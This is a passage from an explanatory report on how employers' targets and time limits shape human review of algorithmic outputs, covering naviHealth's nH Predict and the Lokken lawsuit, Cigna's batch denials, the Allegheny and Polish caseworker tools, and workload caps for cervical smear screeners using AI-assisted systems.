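The documents that Ross and Herman obtained set targets for how closely patients' stays should match the predictions. In 2022, a coordinator's patients were supposed to stay within 3% of the predicted days. In 2023, the limit was less than 1%. This limit applied to a coordinator's patients as a group, so if nH Predict predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their combined stays had to be under 101 days.

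The target left little room for exceptions. One coordinator had 27 patients, including a man in his eighties for whom the software predicted a 17-day stay. If all 27 had the same prediction, the target would allow fewer than five extra days in total. One patient who needed another week would exceed that, unless others left early.

The target may have tightened less in 2023 than it appears from the figures, because the 2023 target counted short stays, which the 2022 document did not mention. Short stays happen when patients soon return to hospital or choose to recover at home. Counting them makes the target easier to meet, sometimes for a bad reason. For example, if a patient predicted to stay 17 days goes back to hospital after three, the coordinator has 14 extra days for other patients.

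A 1% target would be unreasonable for one coordinator even if the predictions were right on average. Suppose individual stays vary around the predictions with a standard deviation of eight days (an invented figure). The total for 27 patients would then typically vary by about 9% through chance, and a coordinator who let every patient stay exactly as long as necessary would miss the target nearly half the time. Over 300 patients, the typical variation would still be almost 3%, so the only dependable way to meet the target is to influence when patients leave.

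Former staff said that managers wanted an explanation when patients stayed longer than predicted. Managers questioned whether coordinators who repeatedly tried to extend stays needed retraining. The former coordinators said that most requests for extensions failed and that some colleagues did not dare to ask. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained that medical directors had ended coverage for patients the staff had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one of the physicians "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

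Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in spring 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late, which she blamed on her caseload. Hers is the only dismissal that Ross and Herman describe in detail, so their reporting is better evidence of the threat of dismissal than of how often managers carried it out.

A naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target used company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. If a coordinator missed it, supervisors would look into the reasons, but they would not apply the target to an individual patient's care. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) later denied the allegations about the target and discipline. It denied whole paragraphs of the complaint, which also accuse the company of deliberately limiting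 its employees' discretion. Since the spokesperson had discussed the target as a real measure, the disagreement seems to be mainly about how managers used it.

### Accountability for agreement

The target made coordinators accountable for agreeing with nH Predict rather than for the accuracy of the result. If the tool allotted 17 days to a patient who needed 25, a coordinator who noticed the mistake and got the stay extended would move eight days away from the target, while one who missed it would stay on target.

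In the model by Huang and colleagues, this could stop people checking. In the worked example, catching an AI error is worth 8 to the worker. If the employer also penalizes the worker for departing from the AI's answer, even when the worker is right, the penalty is subtracted from that 8. The worker stops checking once the penalty reaches about 6.6, which is less than half of the worker's unchanged stake of 14 in a correct result.

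Coordinators at naviHealth may have kept noticing errors. Several described patients they knew were not ready to leave. The target discouraged them from acting on that knowledge, and an employer who reads only the final decisions cannot tell whether a reviewer saw no problem or saw one and kept quiet.

Having a physician sign every denial doesn't remove this pressure, because the pressure applied to approvals. According to UnitedHealth, coordinators could approve a longer stay themselves. But each extra day they approved counted against them, while a denial by the medical director kept them on target.

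Measuring accuracy would have required other data, such as how many patients soon returned to hospital or won their appeals. NaviHealth tracked appeals, but managers treated an appeal as a sign that the coordinator had not prepared the patient well enough for discharge. Lynch said her supervisor told her she had too many. Another former coordinator said a supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that the company could start another review. NaviHealth said it asked about appeals to improve its service, and that repeat denials could follow a real change in circumstances, such as a new ramp at the patient's home.

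The target could also make the predictions look more accurate than they were. If patients leave on the predicted day because the insurer stops paying, their records will match the prediction. Adding those records to the database would train the software to predict similarly short stays.

Several former employees thought nH Predict was useful and blamed how managers applied it. They said coordinators had more freedom to depart from it before UnitedHealth's Optum division took over. If so, the tool stayed the same, but its estimates became instructions when the terms of employment changed. However, Walter's case shows that the problem already existed before the takeover. Former employees who speak to reporters may also be unhappier than those who don't.

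### What the 90% figure measures

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time comes from a lawsuit by patients and their families against UnitedHealth. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company knew of a 90% error rate, on the grounds that appeals reversed more than 90% of denials. The reversal rate can only cover denials that patients appealed, so it doesn't measure what share of all denials or predictions were wrong. UnitedHealth denies the 90% figure and said that it appeared to relate to the whole Medicare Advantage market.

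The complaint also said that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Its footnote cites a 2023 study of 2021 denials and appeals under plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. Those plans are a different kind of insurance, so the number does not apply to naviHealth's patients. If it did, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals, and nobody would know whether the other 99,800 denials were right.

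The US health department's inspector general has since published better figures in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, which covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those, or about 17% of all denials. The true share of wrong denials could be much higher, but it is probably below 95%, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal.

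Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. These denials refused admission to a facility, whereas the 1% target concerned the length of a stay. UnitedHealth also says that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023. If so, naviHealth's reviewers issued these denials without the algorithm, and removing it did not make their decisions reliable.

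Denials rose after naviHealth began working for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth denied 8.7% of requests for care after hospital in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. For admission to skilled nursing facilities, the investigation's figures were 1.4% and 12.6%, according to McKnight's, a trade publication. But UnitedHealth brought in a new reviewing company and a new tool at the same time, and then changed how that company managed its staff, so we cannot tell from these figures how much each change contributed to the increase.

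### The Lokken lawsuit

*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* began in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken broke his leg and ankle in 2022, and his estate alleges that UnitedHealth ended his coverage after about 19 days. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He allowed two to proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's coverage documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, so the court can consider whether the company kept that promise.

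The plaintiffs then sought evidence about the terms on which reviewers worked. UnitedHealth argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny coverage. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on March 9, rejected that argument. It requires the company to hand over documents dating back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-hospital care. The plaintiffs did not get the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees or the tool's source code.

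The documents could help either side. UnitedHealth has also agreed to produce records showing that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied. Those records would weaken the claim that physicians had a financial reason to follow the tool, but they would have no bearing on the coordinators' target.

In May 2026, magistrate judge Shannon Elkins gave the plaintiffs until December 31 to ask the court to approve a class action on behalf of all affected patients, and planned for the case to be ready for trial in December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). On September 1, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts by a month and asked both sides to propose new dates for later steps in the case. It also allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed rate doctrine, which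 limits lawsuits that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. As of September 2026, the court had not approved a class action or decided whether nH Predict had taken the place of clinicians.

### Denials signed in batches

In March 2023, the non-profit news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, another large insurer, barely looked at the claims they rejected. It described a Cigna system called PxDx, which flags a claim when the procedure and the patient's diagnosis are not on Cigna's list of accepted pairs. A doctor then signs the denials in batches. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total, whereas two minutes per claim would have taken 10,000 hours.

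Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for routine tests. It also said that the reviews do not deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. A patient may still have to pay the bill, however. If a denial depends only on whether two codes match, a doctor may have little to add, but then the doctor's signature is not human oversight, because nobody has considered whether this patient had a good reason for the test.

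The reported speed does not prove that Cigna set its doctors a one-second target, because a system that lets a doctor sign many denials at once makes that pace possible without a target. NaviHealth's coordinators spoke to patients and read their records, but their target discouraged them from using what they learned. Requiring more time per case might have improved the reviews at Cigna but would have done much less at naviHealth. A class action against Cigna over PxDx is continuing in a California federal court.

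### Rules on physician review

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, and to have a physician or other suitably qualified professional review a denial before issuing it. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency responsible, told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay, but may not end coverage on the prediction alone; a clinician must reassess the patient first.

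California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further in some respects. An AI tool may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. A licensed physician or other competent professional must make the decision after considering the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation. The law applies only to insurers that California regulates. Federal law largely keeps states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans, so the bill would have given naviHealth's patients little protection.

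Both sets of rules specify who decides and what that person must consider, but neither restricts the targets an employer sets for reviewers. An insurer could have a physician reassess every patient and still measure its coordinators by how closely stays match a prediction. AJMC's *Insurers' AI Denials of Postacute Care Face Senate Scrutiny* reports that the Senate investigators recommended rules to limit the influence of predictive tools on human decisions. This recommendation comes closer to addressing the problem.

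An older federal rule, under the Affordable Care Act, bars most employer and individual health plans from basing a claims reviewer's hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely that person is to support denials. The rule does not cover Medicare Advantage. Even where it applies, an employer could argue that a target for matching the number of days an algorithm predicts is not a target for denials, although reviewers who miss it have usually approved more care.

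In November 2023, weeks before the new Medicare rules took effect, naviHealth gave its staff more freedom over admission requests. Until then, nurses and therapists had to send requests from most long-term nursing home residents to a physician, who, staff said, almost always refused them. The company said it changed the policy after an internal review, not because of government scrutiny, and disputed that refusals were so common. One employee told Ross and Herman that managers then asked staff to record each approval for a nursing home resident in a spreadsheet, and that the employee refused. A spokesperson was unaware of any such instruction. In June 2024, the insurers and contractors in the inspector general's review still denied 40% of requests from nursing home residents, compared with 11% from other patients.

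## Public caseworkers who could overrule a score

At naviHealth, a coordinator who got a patient's stay extended moved further from the target. Two public agencies gave their staff an explicit right to overrule an algorithm, on different conditions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff rejected between a fifth and a third of the tool's strongest recommendations. In Polish job centres, clerks changed fewer than 1% of the categories that software assigned to unemployed people. We would need to know how often each algorithm was wrong to tell from these rates whether the American staff checked its output more than the Polish clerks did.

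### A risk score for hotline calls

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to Allegheny County's hotline, staff decide whether to investigate the family. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score to help them decide. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the tool's first version, which used two statistical models. One estimated the chance that the county would remove the child from home, and the other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again. The tool converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20. Staff saw only the highest score across both models and all the children in the call.

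The tool labelled a call a "mandatory screen-in", meaning that the county should investigate, if any child's removal score was 18 or more. Staff could decline only with a supervisor's approval. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how a caseworker gathered information, made a recommendation, ran the tool and passed the report to a supervisor, who made the final decision. A supervisor who rejected a mandatory label had to document the reasons. The label covered 29% of children in the calls where staff had a choice.

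An override therefore required the caseworker to persuade a supervisor, and the supervisor to do some paperwork. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention no target for how often caseworkers should agree with the score, but they studied caseworkers' decisions, not their pay or discipline.

Staff could also check the score against the call itself and against the county's records, which they could search for earlier reports, criminal history and other details about the family. The tool gave no reasons for its scores, so anyone who doubted one had to go to those records. Many of the staff had done the job before the tool existed and knew how to read the records.

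### When the tool displayed the wrong number

For more than a year, a fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. Database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the calculation could miss part of a family's history with the county. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 calls from August 2016 to December 2017 and compared them with what staff had seen. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right. Some mismatches arose only because information about the adults in a case had changed after the call.

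The tool clearly influenced staff. They investigated about 45% of all calls both before and after its introduction, but the share they investigated among calls that warranted a mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%.

When the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the calls whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the others. If they had simply followed the tool, calls with the same displayed score would have been equally likely to be investigated. Staff seem to have been noticing real risk, because more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

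The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. Staff investigated 66% of all calls that carried a mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They followed most of the mistaken labels, but rejected them somewhat more often than labels in general.

A 2022 reanalysis by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found only 41 calls with a mistaken label. With so few calls, the 57% figure has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the difference from 66% could easily be chance.

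The reanalysis also compared the mislabelled calls with similar unlabelled calls. The mistaken label raised the odds of an investigation by a factor of about 2.4, but this result missed the paper's strict significance threshold (p = 0.02, against a threshold of 0.01). The extra investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Fogliato and colleagues read this as a hint of automation bias in cases where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

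Staff were thus better at investigating despite a mistakenly low score, which needed no special justification, than at rejecting a mandatory label, which needed approval. This would fit with the need for approval discouraging overrides, but it doesn't prove it. Staff may also have feared missing an abused child more than investigating a family unnecessarily. The fault was also not random, so the calls with scores that were too low may have differed in other ways that worried staff.

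The fault also produced errors that were unusually easy to catch, because the tool had the wrong history and the screeners could look up the right one. Their success is weaker evidence that they would notice a correctly calculated but misleading score. It may also have depended on their experience. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced hotline workers followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made these decisions before the tool arrived. As those senior colleagues leave, the county could become less able to catch errors even if its rules stay the same.

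### Wrong by whose standard?

De-Arteaga and colleagues could identify wrong scores by comparing them with what the model should have produced. It is harder to judge whether a correctly calculated score was itself right. Cheng and colleagues found that the tool predicted the outcomes it was trained on better than staff did, but that staff were trying to achieve something else. Staff weighed the allegation and the family's circumstances, including information the model did not have.

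When staff disagreed with the score, they also changed who faced an investigation. In the calls where staff had a choice, investigating every child with a score of 15 or more would have meant investigating 71% of the Black children and 51% of the white children. Staff decisions instead led to investigations of about 62% and 53%. This shows that staff weren't just approving whatever the score indicated, though it doesn't show that each disagreement was correct.

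The county later dropped the model's prediction of repeat reports because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report by its Department of Human Services. A screener who discounted such a score in 2017 might have looked inaccurate by the model's standard while making a decision that was sensible by the county's later one.

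The county fixed the database fault and replaced the first version in November 2018, but still uses the tool. The highest scores now lead to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides that default.

### Categories for the unemployed in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres had to sort every unemployed person into one of three "assistance profiles". In *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska reconstructed how the software did this from a questionnaire with 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age, sex and length of unemployment, came from registration records, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. Each answer carried between 0 and 8 points, with more points meaning that the person was supposedly harder to employ. Women, for example, received one point for their sex. More than 22 points put someone in the second profile,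 and more than 59 put them in the third.

About a third of the unemployed were in the third profile. They could not join the regular programmes, such as training and subsidised jobs, and the alternatives the law offered them were rarely available. The profile's one advantage was free health insurance without any duty to look for work. Nobody could appeal against a profile, so the counsellor's power to change it was an important safeguard.

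Counsellors seldom used their power to change a profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures showing that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, or about one in 170. Almost half the counsellors (49.3%) had changed at least one. At that rate, a counsellor responsible for 234 people, the national average in 2014, would change one or two profiles.

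They give two reasons for this reluctance. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a warning that the system recorded every change.

Counsellors already had little time for each interview. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish foundation that investigated the system with Sztandar-Sztanderska, collected statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people. In one understaffed office, an interview took about seven minutes. Ministry data for 2015 show that 69% of interviews lasted four minutes or less, which leaves at most 15 seconds for each of the counsellor's 16 questions.

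In the model by Huang and colleagues, the time needed to justify a change would make looking for errors less worthwhile, just as the labour of redoing a task does. Financial incentives may also have discouraged changes. The reform that introduced profiling gave extra money to offices with better efficiency figures, which they could pass on to staff as bonuses. An office's figures could suffer if a counsellor moved a hard-to-place client into the second profile and the client joined a programme but found no job.

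### Decisions the log did not record

The 0.58% figure leaves out many of the counsellors' decisions. They chose how to explain each question and which answer to tick, and the unemployed person could not see the options. One question asked what made it hard to take up work and offered 22 answers, but none covered homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless clients whose main problem was that employers wouldn't hire someone without an address. Choices like this could affect the score the software calculated, but the system did not log them as overrides.

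*AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025), a review of AI in city government, argues that discretion can move to less visible places, where it is harder to hold anyone accountable for it. In Poland, the ministry's log may have encouraged this, because a counsellor who adjusted an answer did not have to justify changing the profile.

Changing a profile did not necessarily help the client. The ministry's manual allowed counsellors to change a profile when a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers, because officials worried that people would lie to get better services. Some counsellors made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile, whatever their score. Such changes would be logged as overrides, just like changes that moved someone out of a wrong category.

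The ministry kept the scoring rules secret until Fundacja Panoptykon won a court case for their release. Poland's Supreme Audit Office later found that excluding people in the third profile from most programmes was discriminatory. This finding was one of several reasons the government withdrew the system in 2019.

### What an override rate can show

An override rate mixes three quantities. Let $e$ be the share of the algorithm's outputs that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong outputs that staff change, and $f$ the share of right outputs that they change by mistake. Then

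$$\text{override rate} = e\,c + (1-e)\,f$$

Only $c$ and $f$ describe how well people check. Three invented offices, each with 1,000 cases, show how little the total reveals.

| Office | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs changed | Right outputs changed | Override rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0.6% | 60% |
| B | 200 | 6 | 0 | 0.6% | 3% |
| C | 200 | 40 | 160 | 20% | 20% |

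Offices A and B have the same override rate, but A's staff catch most errors and B's catch hardly any. Office C has by far the highest rate, but its staff change a fifth of the right outputs and a fifth of the wrong ones, which is no better than choosing cases at random.

Better evidence would come from comparing how often caseworkers override scores known to be wrong with how often they override scores known to be right. Identifying those cases requires an independent check, such as a recalculation, a later outcome or the planted errors that Yin and colleagues propose. The Allegheny fault accidentally provided such a check. Staff there rejected 43% of the mistaken labels and 34% of all labels. Someone who rejected 34% of labels at random would also have caught about 34% of the mistakes, so only the nine-point difference is evidence of checking, and 41 calls are too few to measure it well.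 The much larger difference for scores that were too low is more persuasive.

Polish counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, which limits how many errors they could have corrected openly. If 1% of profiles were wrong, those changes fixed at most 58% of the errors, and if 10% were wrong, at most about 6%. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska did not try to measure the tool's accuracy, and "employability" has no agreed true value to measure it against. But a questionnaire that had no way to record homelessness and was often completed in four minutes probably misplaced far more than 0.58% of people. If so, most errors stayed in the system unless a counsellor had already compensated for them when entering the answers.

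### How far the two cases compare

Allegheny's 34% rejection rate covers only the tool's strongest recommendations, whereas the Polish rate covers every profile, including many that nobody had reason to dispute. The Allegheny rate also depends on the counting method. Cheng and colleagues counted each child separately, used data up to May 2018, and found that supervisors rejected 21% of mandatory labels.

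The two groups of staff also had different information. Allegheny's screeners could compare the score with a call and a set of records, and had entered neither into the tool by hand. Polish counsellors had entered two thirds of the answers themselves, so they had little new evidence to check the score against once the software had added up the points. A counsellor who trusted the answers might reasonably accept the total.

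Having to give a written reason can't by itself explain the gap, because Allegheny required one too. But there the supervisor documented the reason during a review that would have taken place anyway, while in Poland a counsellor with a queue of clients had to write it alone, for a log that the ministry might inspect. That extra burden plausibly explains part of the gap, but the two cases differ in too many other ways to say how much.

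### Free to disagree

Making it easy to overrule a score does not guarantee careful checking either. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. Some teams had access to a score from 1 to 20, similar to Allegheny's. These teams read the family's history and the report, discussed them and reached a view before opening the score. A report took about 12 minutes on average.

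This order protected the caseworkers' independence, perhaps too much. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the scores and the teams' decisions, and only two cases in which a high score changed the outcome. Caseworkers dismissed mid-range scores as uninformative. When a score contradicted their judgment, they usually explained why the tool must be wrong instead of reconsidering. Some of these explanations were good, since the tool didn't use information from the current report. Others were based on mistakes, such as the belief that it counted parents' criminal records. The researchers never saw a team question a score that supported its decision.

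Even these teams sometimes felt pressure to conform. One team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision not to investigate "because of the score". In *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025), a design study with social service practitioners, one participant said that if something went wrong, the records would eventually show what the tool had recommended and that "you went and did something else". Even where no rule penalises overrides, staff may expect to have to answer for them and feel safer agreeing with the tool.

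*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides the best evidence that freedom to disagree with a score can work. It reports a randomised trial in another county's child-protection service, with a sample of 4,681. For a random set of reported families, teams could consult a risk score before deciding whether to investigate. They did so in at least 73% of those decisions and kept full control over each one. Children in the group with the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

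The teams with the score did not investigate more of the high-scoring children, so following the score does not explain this result. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score led them to focus on information it did not contain, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that these teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone, and that requiring them to investigate every child above a set score would not have helped. Those estimates rely on modelling, because the trial had no group in which the algorithm decided. It also had no group in which staff needed permission to disagree with the score, so it cannot show how much of the benefit such a requirement would have removed.

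## Pace limits for cervical smear screeners and AI raters

Permission to reject an AI output is of little use to someone who has no time to examine it. A reviewer who must get through 400 items in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If a real check takes four minutes, the day has room for 120 checks, which covers 30% of the items. In general, with $T$ minutes of working time, $n$ items and $t$ minutes per check, the share of items that a reviewer can check properly is at most

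$$\frac{T}{n\,t}$$

The reviewer could instead check every item briefly. In the model by Huang and colleagues, full effort ($s=1$) catches 67% of the AI's errors. If that corresponds to the four-minute check, fully checking 30% of the items catches 20% of all errors, while spending 72 seconds on every item ($s=0.3$) catches 37.5%. Brief checks do better here because the model assumes that the first seconds of a check are the most productive. If the reviewer needs the first minute to read the item, brief checks find almost nothing. Both approaches miss errors that the reviewer could catch at a slower pace, and a bonus does not give the reviewer more time.

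In the United States, federal law limits how many slides a cervical smear screener may examine in a day. Outsourced workers who rate AI output are often supposed to finish each task within a set time, which gives them a minimum pace instead of a maximum.

### From slide quotas to a legal cap

Cytotechnologists examine cells under a microscope. In cervical screening, they check a smear, also called a Pap test, for abnormal cells that may be or become cancerous. Most smears have none. Of 1,500 consecutive cases at a large laboratory, 93.5% were negative (Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2025, *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*). A screener who hurries will therefore usually be right, and may never hear about the cases they got wrong.

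In November 1987, a Wall Street Journal headline described "Pap mills" whose screeners had an "incentive to rush". Paxton (2010) writes in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* that this reporting helped lead to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). Ann Moriarty, who chaired the College of American Pathologists' cytopathology committee, told Paxton that some laboratories had paid screeners by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day, which leaves less than 2.4 minutes per slide over eight hours.

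The current US regulation, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), allows a person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over no less than eight hours. At that limit, the average is 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for only four hours may examine 50. The limit applies to a person's total across all laboratories, so a screener can't examine 100 slides at one and another 60 at a second job that evening.

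The cytology rules limit how much a screener can gain by rushing, although they don't ban payment per slide. The maximum number of slides depends on the hours spent screening, excluding other duties, so a screener who spends six hours on slides can examine at most 75. This stops a laboratory from squeezing a full day's screening into half a day, but it doesn't address the lapses seen in experiments where people did several tasks at once.

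The regulation also forbids laboratories from using the maximum as a performance target. The technical supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener, based on that person's accuracy, and reassess it at least every six months. Personal limits seem to have made little difference. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspected laboratories, estimated in 2010 that 95% to 99% of screeners had limits set at the maximum.

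Bredt had also never seen a laboratory catch one of its own screeners going too fast. Laboratories checked that nobody had exceeded 100 slides but often failed to adjust the limit for hours worked, and learned of the breach only when he did the calculation. A laboratory must then rescreen every slide that the person examined that day, which gives it a reason to care about the limit.

The cap of 100 has little scientific basis. In *Cytology Workload Issues*, a presentation for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Gutierrez (2016) attributes the number to expert consensus. Moriarty nevertheless considers workload limits one of the main reasons that quality has improved since 1988. She also credits the review of earlier slides and closer attention to how often each screener finds abnormalities. Laboratories adopted these measures together, so their history does not show how much the cap contributed.

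### What a 10% recheck can find

A supervisor must confirm every abnormal finding on a cervical smear. The regulation requires a second qualified person to review at least 10% of negative cases before the laboratory reports those results. The reviewed cases must include a random selection and some from patients at higher risk of cervical cancer.

If a screener calls 1,000 slides negative and is wrong about 10 of them, a second person who rechecks a random tenth will see one of the errors on average, and may miss it too. Rechecking more slides from high-risk patients improves the odds of finding errors, but most errors still reach patients as normal results. The recheck is therefore more useful for measuring screeners' accuracy than for correcting their work.

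Rechecking slides gives only a coarse measure of a screener's accuracy. Over six months, a laboratory might recheck 840 negative slides from each screener. It would expect to find about eight errors from a screener who is wrong on 1% of negatives, and about four from one who is wrong on 0.5%. Chance alone typically moves either count by two or three, so a supervisor would struggle to tell the two screeners apart. This may be one reason that so few screeners had a lower personal limit.

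Laboratories also get some evidence of screeners' errors from later diagnoses. When a patient has a new high-grade abnormality or cancer, the laboratory must re-examine any smears it still holds from her previous five years that were reported as normal. It finds these errors too late to prevent the disease, but the screener made them in real work and could not have known which slides the laboratory would re-examine.

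### How a machine-assisted slide counts

In 2003 the FDA approved Hologic's ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans a slide and picks 22 fields of view for the screener to examine. The screener can call the slide negative without examining the rest if those fields look normal, but must go over the whole slide if anything looks abnormal. The FDA limited screeners to 200 slides a day with this system and 170 with a competitor it approved in 2008.

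Those limits left laboratories unsure how to count a slide that a screener had examined both ways. In 2010 the FDA published a common counting method, and Gutierrez gives the time each count implies.

| What the screener examines | Slides counted | Minutes implied |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-selected fields only | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Whole slide, without machine help | 1 | 4.8 |
| Machine-selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 | 7.2 |

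The daily total still can't exceed 100, so if a share $r$ of machine-assisted slides needs a full examination, a screener can handle at most $100/(0.5+r)$ of them a day. That is 200 if no slide needs one, 166 if 10% do and 142 if 20% do.

Counting a slide as 1.5 when the screener examines both the selected fields and the whole slide reserves more time for the slides most likely to be abnormal. Some people in the field thought it should count as one, because the screener already has an impression of the slide from the selected fields. But if the employer also sets a quota for finished slides, examining a whole slide uses up the allowance for two others, so a screener who is behind has a reason to decide that the selected fields look normal.

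The evidence behind the half-slide count was thin. The device makers' workload studies recorded how many slides each screener reviewed and how many hours they worked, but not the time spent on each slide. Gutierrez proposed replacing the fixed counts with personal ones, based on each screener's recent performance and updated every few weeks. If those counts followed speed, a screener who hurried would get a higher limit. He also suggested keeping the counts within a range taken from a study of 102 cytotechnologists, which would reduce this problem but not remove it.

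### Speed and missed abnormalities

*The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes* summarises the clearest figures on speed, which come from work by Elsheikh and colleagues. When screeners went from 5 minutes per slide to 3.7, the share of slides they found abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%, and the false-negative rate rose from 3.8% to 7.0%. Over eight hours, those speeds amount to 96 and about 130 slides, so the false-negative rate nearly doubled even though the faster pace was well within the 200 slides that the FDA had allowed with the imaging system.

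Professional groups pressed for changes in 2012. CETC (2012), a consortium of cytology societies, asked regulators to reassess the limits for imaging systems, focusing on how workload affects sensitivity, the share of abnormal slides that screeners detect. Gill (2012), a consultant, wrote in *Automated Cytology Workload* that almost any lower limit would be an improvement for both manual and imaged slides, but that changing the numbers would not be enough. ASCT (2012), the cytotechnologists' society, wanted flexibility for new technology, pointing out that the 100-slide rule predated automated screening.

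Hologic reached a different conclusion in a study of its newer AI product, finding almost no relationship between cytologists' speed and their sensitivity. *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), the product's instructions for use, reports that 12 cytologists reviewed digital cases at median times ranging from 46 to 148 seconds. The fastest detected 92.3% of abnormal cases and correctly cleared 93.8% of normal ones, while the slowest detected 98.0% but cleared only 72.6%.

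This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Hologic compared different people who each worked at a speed that suited them. A skilled screener may be both fast and accurate and still get worse when a manager demands 30% more slides. Testing for that requires comparing the same people's accuracy at different speeds. The cytologists also didn't work full days on the study, so it gives little information about the last hour of a 200-case day. Rare targets are also easier to miss, and about 36% of the study's cases were abnormal, compared with around 6% in the laboratory that Murphy and colleagues studied.

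### AI-based digital cytology

In January 2024, the FDA authorised Hologic's Genius system, which photographs the whole slide and uses a neural network to pick the cells most likely to matter. According to the FDA's decision summary, available in Innolitics' *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI algorithm*, a slide holds between 5,000 and 100,000 cells. Screeners see a gallery of 30 images, can call up 30 more, and can move around the whole slide on screen. They must look through the entire gallery before deciding, and go back to the glass slide and microscope if still uncertain.

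The 1988 limit applies to this system through the manufacturer's instructions, which federal rules require laboratories to follow for automated and semi-automated screening devices. Under Hologic's instructions, each AI-assisted review counts as half a slide, so a cytologist may review up to 200 cases in no less than eight hours. A case that also needs a full examination under the microscope counts as 1.5 slides. In Hologic's example, 180 cases reviewed only with AI assistance and six reviewed both ways count as 99 slides.

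Hologic, which sells the Genius system, also supplies the evidence for how fast people may work with it. The FDA reviews that evidence, which on average favours the AI. In Hologic's main study, cytologists and pathologists at four laboratories detected 81.5% of high-grade abnormalities and cancers with Genius, compared with 74.0% using only a microscope. They also raised more false alarms with Genius. They detected two thirds of cancers with either method, though the study included few cancers.

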